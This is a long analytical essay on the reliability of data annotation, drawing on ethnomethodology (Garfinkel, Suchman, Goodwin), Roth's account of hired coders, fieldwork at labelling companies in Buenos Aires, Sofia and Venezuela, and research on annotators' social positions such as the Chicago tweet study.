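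The linguist John Gumperz recorded an exchange between two secretaries that makes a better case for the regress. One asks, "Are you going to be here for ten minutes?" and the other tells her to go ahead and take her break. A rule that a question about a co-worker's plans, asked around break time, is a request for cover would wrongly include some ordinary questions and leave out requests worded differently. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, uses the example to question attempts in artificial intelligence to write down the common sense behind everyday behaviour. Researchers had to decide which background knowledge to include, and any rules they had for deciding this depended in turn on "some deeper ad hoc procedures".

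According to Rawls, habit and routine don't fully explain how people follow instructions. A skilled worker in an iron mill may have a routine for turning a hot block or changing the roller settings, but still has to see, within a fraction of a second, that the iron looks wrong and that this is the moment for that routine.

One objection is that some rules need no judgment. A client could, for example, have a program label a comment toxic whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Garfinkel had already accepted that one could write a strict mechanical rule for every item on the coding sheet, but he argued that judgment is needed as soon as someone claims that the entries report real events at the clinic. Likewise, the word list determines which comments the program labels, but someone still has to decide whether a labeled comment such as "damn good cake" is toxic.

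A harder objection is that rules only have to settle the cases that come up. If 98% of the vehicles in a dataset are plainly cars, trucks or buses, and a few rulings deal with most of the rest, it may not matter that nobody could foresee every conceivable vehicle. The regress argument establishes that some judgment always remains, but a client can find out how much only through trials with better guidelines.

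### Plans, maps and guidelines

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, developed the idea in a study of people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Her report became a well-known book in 1987. The system's designers, like many cognitive scientists at the time, assumed that people act by carrying out plans, so a machine could understand its users by working out those plans.

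Suchman opens by contrasting two kinds of navigator. The European navigator charts a course in advance and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all action, "however planned or unplanned", is like the Trukese navigator's. People use plans as resources for thinking about what to do or explaining what they have done, but plans don't determine the action itself.

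Plans are still useful on this view. Suchman compares a plan to a map. The mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also see the terrain. A traveller can't learn from the map alone how to match it to the hills in front of them, but people use maps successfully every day.

Guidelines work in much the same way. Their author can write "label pickups as trucks" without defining a pickup, because the annotators have seen pickups before and will have the photograph in front of them. Guidelines that left nothing to the annotator would have to be about as detailed as the photographs themselves, which would make them too long to use. Suchman also points out that when people describe their actions afterwards in terms of a plan, they leave out the improvising. So even when a dataset's documentation correctly states that annotators followed the guidelines, readers may learn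 very little from it about what the annotators did.

### Matching soil to a colour chart

The argument also applies to tasks that look like plain measurement, not only to vague concepts such as toxicity. For *Professional Vision* (Goodwin, 1994), the linguistic anthropologist Charles Goodwin videotaped students at an archaeological field school as they recorded the colour of the soil they had dug up.

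The students had a Munsell chart, a standard set of colour samples that archaeologists use worldwide, and a form with spaces for the soil's colour, texture and consistency. A student took some soil on a trowel, squirted it with water and held it under a page of the chart. Each colour sample had a hole next to it through which the soil was visible. The student moved the trowel from hole to hole to find the best match and wrote down its code.

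Even with this equipment, matching the colour takes judgment. The samples are glossy and soil never is, so the two never look exactly alike. The soil's colour also often falls between two samples. Students looking at the same soil and the same page sometimes disagreed. The finished form has only one code for colour, so a later reader can't tell whether the students saw the match at once or argued about it.

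A second paper, Goodwin's *Practices of Color Classification* (1996), explains that the chart identifies a colour by a sample, a code such as 10YR 3/4, and a name such as "dark yellowish brown". A student can compare soil directly only with the sample. Researchers can use the numbers in statistical analysis, and journal readers can understand the names without owning the chart, which cost $80. But one name can cover several samples. On the page that Goodwin reproduces, "dark yellowish brown" covers 3/4, 3/6, 4/4 and 4/6.

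Measured agreement therefore depends partly on how fine the categories are. If one student writes 3/4 and the other writes 4/4, they disagree, but if they had to record color names instead, both would write "dark yellowish brown" and agree, even though what each of them saw would be unchanged. A team can also raise its agreement by merging categories, but it then loses a distinction that someone may later need.

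Goodwin's example also shows that a situated judgment can be a choice between very similar options. Two students who disagree about neighbouring browns would presumably not disagree about whether the soil was brown or blue. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay had used the same kind of chart with speakers of many languages, and found that the speakers placed the best examples of their basic colour terms in roughly the same parts of the spectrum. Goodwin counts this among the central achievements of cognitive anthropology, but he objects that Berlin and Kay gave everyone the same experimental task and never looked at how people classify colours at work. Both findings can be true, since human eyesight may narrow the choice to a few samples, and the archaeologist's training and circumstances may then determine which one goes on the form.

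### Agreement on checking days

Garfinkel's coders and Goodwin's students seem to have been trying to get the right answer. *Hired Hand Research* (1966), by the sociologist Julius Roth, includes a first-person account from a project whose coders had stopped believing there was one. They observed patients and recorded what they saw as numbers, using categories someone else had designed. If they couldn't hear what two patients were saying, they were supposed to enter a question mark. As "the purgatory of writing numbers on pieces of paper" wore on, they entered more and more question marks.

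Every two months the project tested whether the coders agreed. They hated these checks. They considered the coding system unreliable, and they chose categories largely by their own sense of what an interaction was really about. But the research could not continue without an acceptable score, so on checking days they arranged among themselves to produce a reliability coefficient of .70.

The figure correctly measured how well the coders' answers matched on those days, but it didn't cover the weeks between, when they worked differently. Roth did not accuse the coders of acting unethically. He thought such behaviour was inevitable when people who had no say in the research were given large amounts of tedious work. One account can't establish that, since other hired coders may have been conscientious, and people who cheat for different reasons may never write about it. But one such project is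 enough to show that a respectable agreement score doesn't prove that coders followed the instructions, or even tried to.

Roth's case differs from Garfinkel's. Roth's coders knew they were faking, and a manager could have caught them by checking an ordinary day's work without warning. The ad hoc judgment Garfinkel described involves no deceit, and a surprise check wouldn't reveal it, because honest coders use it every day.

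### Unsound labels or shared training?

The ethnomethodological argument is compatible with accurate labels, though it is sometimes taken to mean that labels are arbitrary. If every use of an instruction depends on unwritten judgment, then so do the uses that turn out well. Garfinkel compared coders who recognise a clinic event in a folder to people who have to know English to recognise a sound as an English word. Transcripts of speech depend on that kind of knowledge and are still useful. The crowdworkers who sorted the CIFAR10H photographs also had to rely on what they already knew about animals and vehicles, and their most popular answer was almost always right.

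The argument implies that labels depend on training that annotators share, whether from a supervisor or from everyday experience with things like trucks and frogs. Goodwin's videotapes include an example of such training. Ann, a professor, is drawing a map of the layers of soil in a trench wall, and asks Sue, her student, to measure the ground surface "to about ninety". Sue moves her tape measure to the 90 mark. Before Sue reads out any numbers, Ann stops her and explains that she wants the points from where Sue is standing up to 90. The instruction could be read in two ways, and Ann could correct the wrong reading because she could see what Sue was doing. An annotator who works alone on a platform, and learns only that a reviewer has rejected the item, gets much less help.

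Shared training can also lead people to agree on nonsense. In an experiment that Suchman recounts, Garfinkel had students put their personal problems to a counsellor in another room, who could answer only yes or no. The answers were random, but the students found sensible advice in them. If an answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had since learned more or had some deeper purpose. One student asked about coming to school every evening to study, received a "no", and reported that the counsellor had advised against it.

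This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who relies on labels. People who expect a pattern can find one in noise and feel that they have understood something. The UCLA coders' confidence that they had recorded "what really happened" is therefore weak evidence that they had. Their agreement is only slightly better evidence, because both knew the clinic and would have filled the gaps in similar ways. An outside check is still necessary, and ethnomethodology gives no reason to think one is always impossible. Someone can count intake conferences or send a soil sample to a laboratory. It is less clear what outside check would work for a comment that some people find insulting.

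Some of the most practical advice on handling this problem comes from the same tradition. Conversation analysis, the detailed study of how people organise their talk, grew out of Garfinkel's work. Its practitioners have good reason to distrust coding, since it turns a remark made at a particular point in a conversation into an entry in a table, but they still code when they want to count things. In *Coding Social Interaction*, Clayman and Heritage (2025) recommend starting with close analysis of individual cases in context and building the categories from those. Researchers then have to decide what counts as a case, including when someone only partly performs an action or performs two at once, before testing and revising the scheme. Once full coding begins, they need methods for keeping it reliable and for promoting "a common coding culture" among the coders.

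With that last phrase, Clayman and Heritage concede Garfinkel's main point, because a written scheme that settled every case would need no culture around it. But they treat the shared practice as something a team can build and maintain, whereas Garfinkel mainly wanted to expose it. Olszewski, Macey and Lindstrom (2006), in *The practical work of &lt;coding&gt;*, had looked at how researchers do this. The researchers inevitably met incongruities, which they resolved while creating agreement, maintaining the integrity of the codes and getting the work finished. These aims can conflict, since the quickest way to finish may be to let one person's reading stand.

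A common coding culture also makes labels less independent when coders settle hard cases together. A team that wants both a common culture and independent labels could train annotators together, have them label separately, and record which cases they discussed and what they decided. Later users could then see which labels came from a joint decision, and could disagree with it.

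## The view that clients and managers impose the meaning of labels

Garfinkel's coders settled most unclear cases by themselves, but an annotator at a labelling company is more likely to ask someone senior, who may in turn ask the client. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, concluded that research on biased labels had paid too much attention to annotators' personal prejudices. In their account, clients decide what the labels mean, and managers make sure annotators comply. Miceli and Schuessler put this most strongly in *Data Annotation for Computer Vision*, a 2021 Lamarr Institute article, where they write that differences in power shape image datasets "much more" than annotators' subjectivity does.

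### Fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia

The study began in June 2019 at a company in Buenos Aires with around 200 data workers, mainly young people from slums and other very poor neighbourhoods. In July it moved to a much smaller company in Sofia with three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, nearly all of them refugees from the Middle East. Both companies practise "impact sourcing", meaning they deliberately hire people from poor or vulnerable groups and sell their work at low prices.

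Over several weeks, the researchers watched people work, sometimes joined in, and read clients' instructions. They also conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at labelling companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and with staff at a Berlin company that buys labelled images, though not from either of the two companies they observed.

The researchers used grounded theory, a method of building an explanation from the material instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They tagged passages in their notes and transcripts with 28 codes, sorted the codes into seven groups, and combined several groups into one core idea, "imposition of meaning". They were in effect annotating their own data, so Garfinkel's worry about coders applies to them too. They had chosen companies with clear hierarchies because it would be easier to trace decisions to particular people, and they expected tensions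 over power to be more prominent among vulnerable workers. They acknowledge this, and also that combining the groups into one core idea was an interpretive choice.

The interviews in Sofia have a further weakness. The company's founder proposed the interviewees, and many of them spoke limited English, so the researchers had to simplify their questions and ask people to demonstrate the work.

### Damaged cars, a gas station and faces

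In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. They picked the damaged part from a list that included doors, tyres and hoods, drew a polygon around the damage, and then chose its type and severity. Eva, the founder (the names are code names), believed the client was developing an app for reporting damage to insurers, but she wasn't certain. Ali, who selected the annotators, briefed them and reviewed their work, didn't know what the labels were for. He hadn't asked, because clients' instructions normally contained "all we need".

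Five annotators worked on the project from home. They first came to the office, where Eva explained the client's instructions in English and Ali translated them into Arabic. They then sent Ali their questions online. If he was unhappy with the polygons, or if different people's labels were visibly inconsistent, he called the annotators in and worked alongside them for a few hours. Eva thought these "alignment meetings" were important for "the standardization of everyone's understanding". The team needed some way to align their judgments because dents have no sharp edges or natural scale of severity.

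The second project was a test. A large corporation in Argentina had asked several labelling companies to count and classify the vehicles in video footage from a gas station, and planned to hire whichever did best. Unusually, the corporation supplied no categories. In Buenos Aires, three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst started on the first hour of video, and some of them soon lost count. The team leader suggested agreeing on categories first, so that each annotator could count only one category. They quickly settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, and later added pickups, SUVs and semi-trucks. But they weren't sure whether an SUV was a car, or whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories.

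The team didn't enjoy having so much freedom. "We are not really used to this kind of ambiguity," said Elisabeth, the reviewer. Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. She also noticed that assigning one annotator to each category saved time but left no second count to compare with the first, and she thought the client would refuse to pay for cross-checking. The team therefore could not calculate any of the usual measures of agreement.

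The third project, also in Sofia, used everyday pictures such as selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. The client was a local company, and Eva said the labels were for a facial recognition model. Annotators drew a box around each face and gave it a sex, an age group and one of seven "ethnicities": Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list mixes nationalities with much broader groups and has no obvious place for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the annotation company's workers came from.

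Ali was surprised that the researchers kept asking how anyone could assign such labels from a photograph. "It's not difficult, it's easy!" he told them. To show how he recognised a person over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes, apparently to point out wrinkles that the researcher could barely see. No annotator had brought him a question about the project, and the others also called it straightforward. Ali gave the lower age limit for "woman" as 15, but the instructions set it at 16. A reviewer could hardly catch this mistake, because nobody can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old from a selfie.

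Miceli and colleagues take this ease as a sign that the categories had come to seem natural, but there are other possible explanations. Ali was answering for a project he managed, in a language he spoke imperfectly, to a visitor his employer had let in. A task can also feel easy because nobody ever corrects the work. If the researchers had given the same faces to two annotators separately, they could have checked whether the labels that felt obvious also matched.

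Eva considered the project one of the company's most controversial. She said that if the annotators had been unsure, she would have asked the client, because "we usually obey everything that they say". An intern named Anna suspected that clients would rather hire a company "that doesn't ask too many questions". Both spoke from the supplier's side, and the study includes no interview with the client who ordered the work on faces.

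### How doubts travel upwards

Elisabeth said that an annotator in Buenos Aires who is unsure usually asks a reviewer. If the reviewer can't answer, the question goes to the team leader, then to the quality department, and then to a contact person at the client's company. The client has the final say, and Elisabeth assumed that the contact person also had superiors to consult. The researchers found that people at both companies resolved doubts this way more often than by discussing them with peers or comparing independent labels.

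Elisabeth also recalled a project on which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected the work. She decided that she had "been wrong all along". If the disagreement was about what the client meant by a label, the client's answer settled it, but if it was about what was in the picture, Elisabeth could have been right. The company treats these two kinds of disagreement alike when it lets the client settle every doubt.

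The researchers asked people at both companies, and the managers in Iraq, Kenya and India, what "quality" meant. They all said, in one form or another, that it means doing what the client expects. This definition is workable for a supplier, which can seldom check whether a label is true but can always ask the client what it wants. But it leaves validity entirely to the client. A client who receives a report of 98% quality may think that someone has checked whether the labels are true, when the supplier has only checked whether they follow the instructions.

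The chain can be longer than the one Elisabeth described. Large clients sometimes have several companies label the same data and compare the results, or pay outside consultants to evaluate a supplier, and some labelling companies pass part of a big order on to others. Nobody records who settled which question, so holding anyone responsible for a harmful label becomes hard. Miceli and colleagues therefore want datasets to come with a record of who made these decisions.

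### Symbolic power

Miceli and colleagues used the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power to explain why annotators believed that the client was right, since payment alone could explain why they did what the client asked. Symbolic power is the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as legitimate and natural. Wacquant and Akçaoğlu (2017), in *Practice and symbolic power in Bourdieu*, define it more briefly as "the capacity for consequential categorization".

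Bourdieu, in *Identity and Representation*, explains the idea with the example of Occitan. People call it a language, although it is the sum of many dialects and, strictly speaking, nobody speaks it. Regional activists who name the area "Occitanie" are trying to bring a region into existence by describing it as though it already existed. They can succeed only if others accept their authority to name it, just as "I authorize you to go" authorizes nothing unless the speaker has the right to give permission. When a classification succeeds, people forget that someone chose it. Bourdieu calls such classifications arbitrary, meaning that they could have been different and that they follow from the interests of whoever was in a position to impose them.

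Miceli and colleagues argue that people in the labelling companies took both the categories and the client's authority for granted. Most annotators thought the client's labels were correct and obvious, and people assumed that those higher up knew better which label was right. Even someone who disliked a category tended to think that whoever was paying had the right to choose it.

The evidence about authority is the stronger of the two, and the best of it comes from the gas station project. The client had given no instructions about categories, yet the team spent its time trying to guess what they would have been. According to the researchers, the annotators' main question became "what would the client want?" instead of what the video contained. The team had an ordinary commercial reason for this, because it was competing for a contract.

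The evidence about the categories is harder to interpret because, as Miceli and colleagues acknowledge, the client's labels mostly matched how the annotators already saw the images. An annotator who labels a bus "bus" may agree with the client. When the team in Buenos Aires was left to itself, it quickly produced a list of vehicles that any client might have written. Bourdieu could reply that shared categories are themselves left over from earlier struggles over who gets to classify. That is a serious answer for ethnic categories but a weak one for buses, since Bourdieu accepts that divisions have more basis in reality when the things they group together resemble one another more closely.

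The theory is also difficult to refute, because annotators' objections to a category count as evidence that someone imposed it, and their silence counts as evidence that they no longer notice the imposition. An experiment could help to separate real agreement from habit by giving some annotators the photographs with the client's list and asking others to describe the same people in their own words. If the second group rarely mentioned ethnicity, or grouped people differently, the list would have changed what the dataset recorded. Miceli and colleagues made no comparison of this kind and did not analyse the labels themselves, so they have no measurement to support the claim that power matters "much more" than subjectivity. The hate-speech experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe comes a little closer, because it shows that task designers have some influence on the labels, but it doesn't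 compare that influence with the differences between annotators.

### What clients wrote in 210 instruction documents

A second study has clearer cases of annotators recognising that the client's view differed from their own. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three crowdwork platforms operating in Venezuela and a labelling company in Argentina. They collected 210 instruction documents, conducted 55 interviews (41 with data workers), and signed up to the platforms to try the tasks. The Argentine company, which they call Alamo, seems to be the one in the earlier study, and the two studies share several interviewees, so most of the independent evidence comes from Venezuela.

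"Dispositif" is a French word for a device or arrangement. The philosopher Michel Foucault used it for a set of things that together lead people to behave in a certain way and to accept this as normal. In a prison, for example, the written rules, the guards' routines and the walls all affect what prisoners do, and none would have the same effect without the others. Miceli and Posada looked for the equivalents in data work: what clients write, what people do with it, and the software and other objects they use.

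In many of the documents, a US perspective was the default. In one task, "foreign language" meant any language except English. In another, all the examples of a "mail truck" belonged to the US Postal Service. In a third, annotators sorted faces by race using almost the same list as the example in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, and could choose "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. Many of the Latin American annotators said that the scheme made no sense to them. Miceli and Posada think that such lists follow American definitions of protected groups because clients want to reduce their legal risk. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the documents.

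Other instructions followed from what the client planned to sell. Annotators working for a social media company had to decide whether a post was "building awareness". A post praising a restaurant's food and karaoke counted, but one that just said the author was eating there did not. Posts about the author's life or about politics were also excluded, so a campaigner's appeal would not have counted as building awareness.

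Clients also removed ambiguity by providing no label for it. In one task, annotators marked the face inside a box as male, female or "other", and "other" was for boxes that contained no face. An annotator who saw a face but couldn't tell the person's sex had to guess. Annotators who judged search queries had to keep to the "dominant or common" meaning of a word like "apple", which may differ between Caracas and California. In a task about racist images, the client told annotators not to count an antisemitic cartoon that the researchers considered plainly racist. The client may have had a reason, such as a separate task for religious hatred, but the annotators couldn't know.

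The documents stated the consequences of mistakes bluntly. In one, the client assured annotators that "we value your individual opinion" and, a few lines later, warned that anyone who gave low-quality answers would be "banned and not paid". On the platforms, such a document was often the only training people received. At Alamo, the threats were not in writing, but annotators heard about their mistakes when reviewers checked their work.

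The software reinforced the documents, because annotators usually chose labels from a drop-down menu and could not add to it. Miceli and Posada saw data workers help to create the categories only once, on a vehicle project that may well have been the gas station one. The client wanted the labels in "neutral Spanish", without Argentine idioms, so the team debated which names for vehicles the client would consider neutral.

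### Agreement or dependence

Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts on one of the platforms, did not take the client's categories for granted. The real posts were more complicated than the examples in the instructions, so Gonzalo had to decide what counted as hate, but the client marked answers it disagreed with as wrong. Gonzalo thought the client would not regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and that a Latino would read it differently.

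Gonzalo could see exactly where the two views differed, and he went along with the client's because of the money. Symbolic power, as Bourdieu describes it, therefore doesn't explain this case. The platform workers in Venezuela earned about 20 dollars a week on average, and they put the country's minimum wage at the time at around one dollar a month. In Argentina, Alamo preferred not to hire applicants who seemed able to find a job elsewhere. The company described this as part of its social mission, and it probably was, but it also meant that few of its staff could afford to lose their jobs.

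The explanations call for different remedies. Annotators who comply against their own judgment have objections that a client could learn from, but most had no safe way to raise them. Platform workers generally had no way to send comments to clients, though one platform invited comments on some tasks. At Alamo, annotators' concerns went through so many managers that they hardly ever reached the client. Annotators who find the categories obvious, as Ali did, would have little to report even if they could contact the client directly, so someone else would have to question the list.

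Workers also do more than obey. Alamo's workers had organised to win fixed salaries and benefits. Venezuelan workers used private online groups to warn one another about faulty tasks and unreliable clients, and they wrote Spanish guides to English instructions that many of them could not read well. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025), which combines a survey with interviews, likewise describes Spanish-speaking data workers in Latin America as having some capacity to act for themselves.

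But workers can have control over their work without having control over the labels. A worker who wrote a guide to a hate-speech task promised colleagues the most important tips for avoiding a ban. Such guides help workers give the answers that the platform accepts, so that they can keep earning. The workers' solidarity therefore probably makes their labels more uniform, and closer to what the client wanted, than if everyone worked alone.

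### What a client is entitled to decide

Miceli (2022), in *Whose Truth?*, a dissertation based largely on fieldwork at two labelling companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, concludes that clients can impose their preferred "truth values" on data as long as they can pay people to apply them. The phrase covers both definitions and factual claims. A client's decision to count pickups as trucks is a definition, which can be useful or useless but not false, but the client can be mistaken about whether a particular photograph shows a pickup.

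Clients are surely entitled to choose definitions for their own products. One of the Venezuelan platforms put new annotators through an unpaid week-long "boot camp", where they learned "to think like a machine and not like a human". Cecilia, who had taken the course, recalled the trainers' explanation that if an annotator labels a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car will treat it as one, and something terrible could happen. An annotator may reasonably believe that a police car is just a car, but the software has to distinguish the two. The label is imposed, in the sense that the annotator had no choice, but that doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with it.

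Miceli and colleagues concede much of this. They object to standardisation guided by profit alone, not to standardisation itself, and they don't accuse clients of bad intentions. They also report that hierarchy made the work easier for annotators. The annotators preferred clear instructions, simple software and a short list of labels, and felt overwhelmed without them, as most people would under tight deadlines.

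Some clients also share the decisions. Alamo's most important customer, a large e-commerce corporation, drafted its instructions with Alamo's project managers and team leaders. For one project, workers photographed their own and their relatives' identity documents and made altered copies with a different name, address or portrait. They then labelled each image as "authentic" or "fake" and recorded what had been changed. Several had been uneasy about using their documents, and managers had to reassure them while keeping most of the client's plans secret. The client had power over these workers, but their labels had a very firm basis because they had made the fakes themselves. So unequal power between client and worker may be unfair without making the labels inaccurate.

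A client can also choose a definition that doesn't suit its own purposes. In one set of instructions for labelling street scenes, "pedestrian" included people sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge. The client later had to add a label for people lying down. Miceli and Posada infer that the client hadn't thought of people who sleep on the street. An annotator could easily have pointed out the gap if the client had asked.

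The client's right to decide what a label means is most doubtful when the label describes other people. The person in a selfie that an annotator labels "Latino" never agreed to the category. Nor did the people whom a moderation system fails to protect agree to the client's definition of hate, which leaves them out. A company enforcing American rules may still need a definition based on American law, but its labels then record whether a post breaks those rules, and "hate speech" is a misleading name for them.

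### How much discretion remains

Garfinkel and Miceli's group agree that written instructions don't produce labels by themselves, but they disagree about how much the person applying them contributes. Garfinkel's students used their knowledge of the clinic to decide what a folder showed, so replacing them with people who had never seen a clinic would have changed the results. In the labelling companies, replacing one annotator with another should change much less, because the menu, the reviewers and the client would push both towards the same answers. A company could test this by giving the same photographs to two teams under one set of managers and to a third team under different managers.

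The annotators in Sofia had little discretion partly because they knew little about what the labels were for. Suppose a car door has a brown streak that could be rust or mud. An annotator who knows that the labels are for insurance claims can work out that mud doesn't matter and that old rust probably isn't accident damage. Someone who has only the words "damaged area" has to ask. When clients keep their plans secret, more questions go up the hierarchy. Workers at Alamo told Miceli and Posada that knowing more about clients and their products would help them do their job better.

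Annotators still have to use some judgment. Ali had to decide which faces had enough wrinkles, and Gonzalo had to deal with posts unlike any of the examples. Reviewers can correct such decisions only when they look at the item and disagree. If an annotator guesses that a Korean face is "Japanese" and the reviewer can't tell either, the label goes into the dataset, although no client or manager chose it. Clients therefore probably have more influence over which categories exist than over how annotators apply them to items that nobody queries.

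The fieldwork dates from 2019 to 2021, but *Reimagining Data Work*, drawing on earlier research, reports that people still accept annotation instructions as "correct" or "indisputable". The view applies less well to the domain experts whom AI companies now hire, because a client that needs a specialist usually lacks the knowledge to dictate the answer. But the client still chooses the questions and decides which specialists to rehire.

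## The view that labels express the annotator's social position

Gonzalo, the platform worker who expected his client to see nothing hateful in "kick the latinos out", kept his own interpretation to himself. Many researchers think clients lose information they need when annotators do this. They argue that people's judgments of insults, harm or fairness depend partly on their positionality, meaning the social identity and experience from which they interpret things. On this view, disagreement between annotators often reflects who was judging, and a team loses that information when it combines their labels into one.

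Suppose 1,000 people label two comments, and 100 of them belong to a minority group. The first comment is mildly rude, and 18% of each group call it offensive, which is 18 minority members and 162 others. The second contains a phrase that mainly the minority recognises as an insult, so 90 minority members and 90 others call it offensive. A majority vote marks both comments as acceptable. Publishing the full counts doesn't distinguish the comments either, because 180 of the 1,000 people call each one offensive. Readers can see that the second comment offends nearly everyone in the minority only if the dataset links each label to some information about the person who gave it.

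### Annotators as interchangeable parts

Most datasets don't keep the link between a label and the person who gave it. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the habit of ignoring who annotates with the methods of experimental psychology. Computers let psychologists show everyone the same material and time the answers precisely. The participants were mostly students at Western universities, but the psychologists assumed that the results would hold for people in general. This was sometimes true. Fitts's law, which describes how people lose accuracy as they move faster, came from experiments with pencil, paper and a stopwatch, and it still holds up. The assumption is much riskier for judgments such as whether a joke is insulting.

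Machine learning researchers made a similar assumption on a larger scale. The team behind ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, used about 49,000 annotators on Mechanical Turk and broke the work into questions that a worker could answer with a click. Smart and colleagues argue that this design makes sense only if it doesn't matter which worker gets which question. They draw a parallel with psychology but don't claim to give a single history of annotation, so their paper is not evidence that ImageNet's designers took the idea from psychology.

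They also point out that whereas psychologists generalised from Western students to everyone else, annotation companies often have people in poorer countries judge photographs and posts from richer ones. An annotator who doesn't know that gay speakers have reclaimed a particular slur may mark a friendly message as hateful. Engineers who think of annotators as interchangeable have no reason to look for this kind of mistake.

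### From unclear sentences to different readers

Early criticism of the idea that each item has a single correct label focused more on unclear language than on annotators' social backgrounds. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) described seven "myths" about annotation, most of which they blamed on an outdated ideal of truth. They proposed "crowd truth", which involves asking many people about each item and treating the spread of answers as a guide to the range of reasonable interpretations.

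*False Positive and Cross-relation Signals in Distant Supervision Data* (2017) applies the idea to 2,500 sentences. Crowdworkers judged which of 16 relations, if any, each sentence expressed between people, organisations and places. Disagreement about one sentence may mean that the sentence is unclear, while disagreement about one relation across many sentences may mean that its definition is ambiguous. A worker who disagrees with everyone else even on clear sentences is probably careless or cheating. Each sentence gets a score for how clearly it expresses a relation, instead of a yes or no, and the calculation does not take the workers' backgrounds into account.

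Aroyo and Welty also made a much stronger claim, that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement. This claim goes too far for photographs of frogs and trucks, and it undermines the case for listening to minorities. If agreement made a label true, a majority who missed an insult would be right that there was none. People who defend the minority's reading usually mean that the majority has overlooked something.

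### Aggression in Chicago tweets

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compares four annotators in Chicago and shows what a majority can overlook. The researchers were building a system to detect routes to violence among gang-involved young people, using 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users. A local violence-prevention organisation helped them hire two Black Chicagoans, a community member and an outreach worker, who knew the neighbourhoods, the slang and the gangs. Two social work students, one Black and one white, labelled the same tweets. Each annotator marked whether a tweet expressed aggression, loss or substance use.

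| Annotator | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Second student | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| First local annotator | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Second local annotator | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The rates for loss and substance use were fairly close, so one group was not simply quicker to apply labels. But in about 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the local annotators saw it and the students did not. Many of these tweets showed hand gestures. The local annotators could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. The two students hardly disagreed with each other about gestures, because neither connected them with aggression. Ten more students would probably have missed the aggression too, making the majority larger and more confident.

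This part of the result fits the measurement view quite well. The local annotators knew what the gestures meant, so they were better instruments, and a team that could identify them would give their labels more weight. Social position matters here because it is how they learned what the gestures meant.

Part of the disagreement may also come from what each group had at stake. Patton and colleagues suggest that the local annotators may have flagged more tweets to keep their community safe, since someone they knew could die if they missed a threat. The students may have flagged fewer because they didn't want to reinforce a stereotype of young Black people as violent. If so, the two groups could understand a tweet in the same way and still set different thresholds for "aggression", and no fact about the gesture would settle who was right.

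The study can't separate these explanations, because it had two people in each group and the groups also differed in preparation. The students took a course of about two weeks, whereas the researchers deliberately let the local annotators decide for themselves what counted as aggression. The local annotators also worked fast and admitted in interviews that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident. Race alone is a poor explanation, because the Black student, like the white one, marked fewer than 5% of the tweets as aggressive.

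### What 346 papers can establish

*The Consensus Trap*, the review that treats majority votes as a way of presenting one group's outlook as the truth, overstates the Chicago study's results. The review says that the students "consistently underestimated aggression", which assumes that the local annotators were right. It also reports as a finding the study's suggestion that the local annotators' labels came from a protective attitude towards their community.

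The review covers papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven conferences. The reviewers collected 30,897 records, filtered them by keyword, screened about 3,000 by title and abstract, and kept 346. Three reviewers read these papers and grouped the findings into themes. The reviewers conclude that annotators' beliefs, race, gender and location affect how they read an item. For example, annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. Majority votes then tend to favour a Western, white and male reading. The reviewers think statistical models that treat annotators as "noisy sensors" wrongly count cultural differences as random error. They want datasets to preserve the spread of labels and the annotators' reasons, and experts from the affected communities to have a veto over automated labels.

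*The Consensus Trap* gives few figures that indicate the size of the problem. One comes from jury learning, a method in which a developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury of annotators and a model predicts how that jury would label a comment. Changing the jury's make-up changed 14% of the decisions about toxicity. That is a lot for a platform that handles millions of comments, though most decisions stayed the same.

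The review is good evidence that many researchers have found such effects, in settings from street safety to disability. Readers can infer little from it about how common or large the effects are, because the reviewers sorted findings into themes and did not pool the measurements. The selection also favors critics of ground truth, who often publish at the three conferences on human-computer interaction and fairness that supplied about three-quarters of the papers. Only 18 papers come from NeurIPS, a huge machine learning conference, where the reviewers applied a stricter filter. A paper could qualify by using the term "positionality" or "epistemic justice", but "label noise" or "Dawid–Skene" also sufficed.

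### Asking annotators about themselves

If background affects labels, a team could ask annotators to explain how. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Label from Somewhere* with 30 crowdworkers on the research platform Prolific, and also interviewed five of them. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had influenced their judgment, and wrote a short explanation.

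A form that records someone as "Black, female" would leave out much of what the workers explained. One Black woman connected her objection to the job advertisement with her gender and her objection to the beauty advertisement with her ethnicity. A woman who was unhappy with her skin said the phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made her feel good, while another complained that "it flat out says that I am not pretty enough for society". Another worker called the job advertisement very fair, but then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude people who are fluent in a second language.

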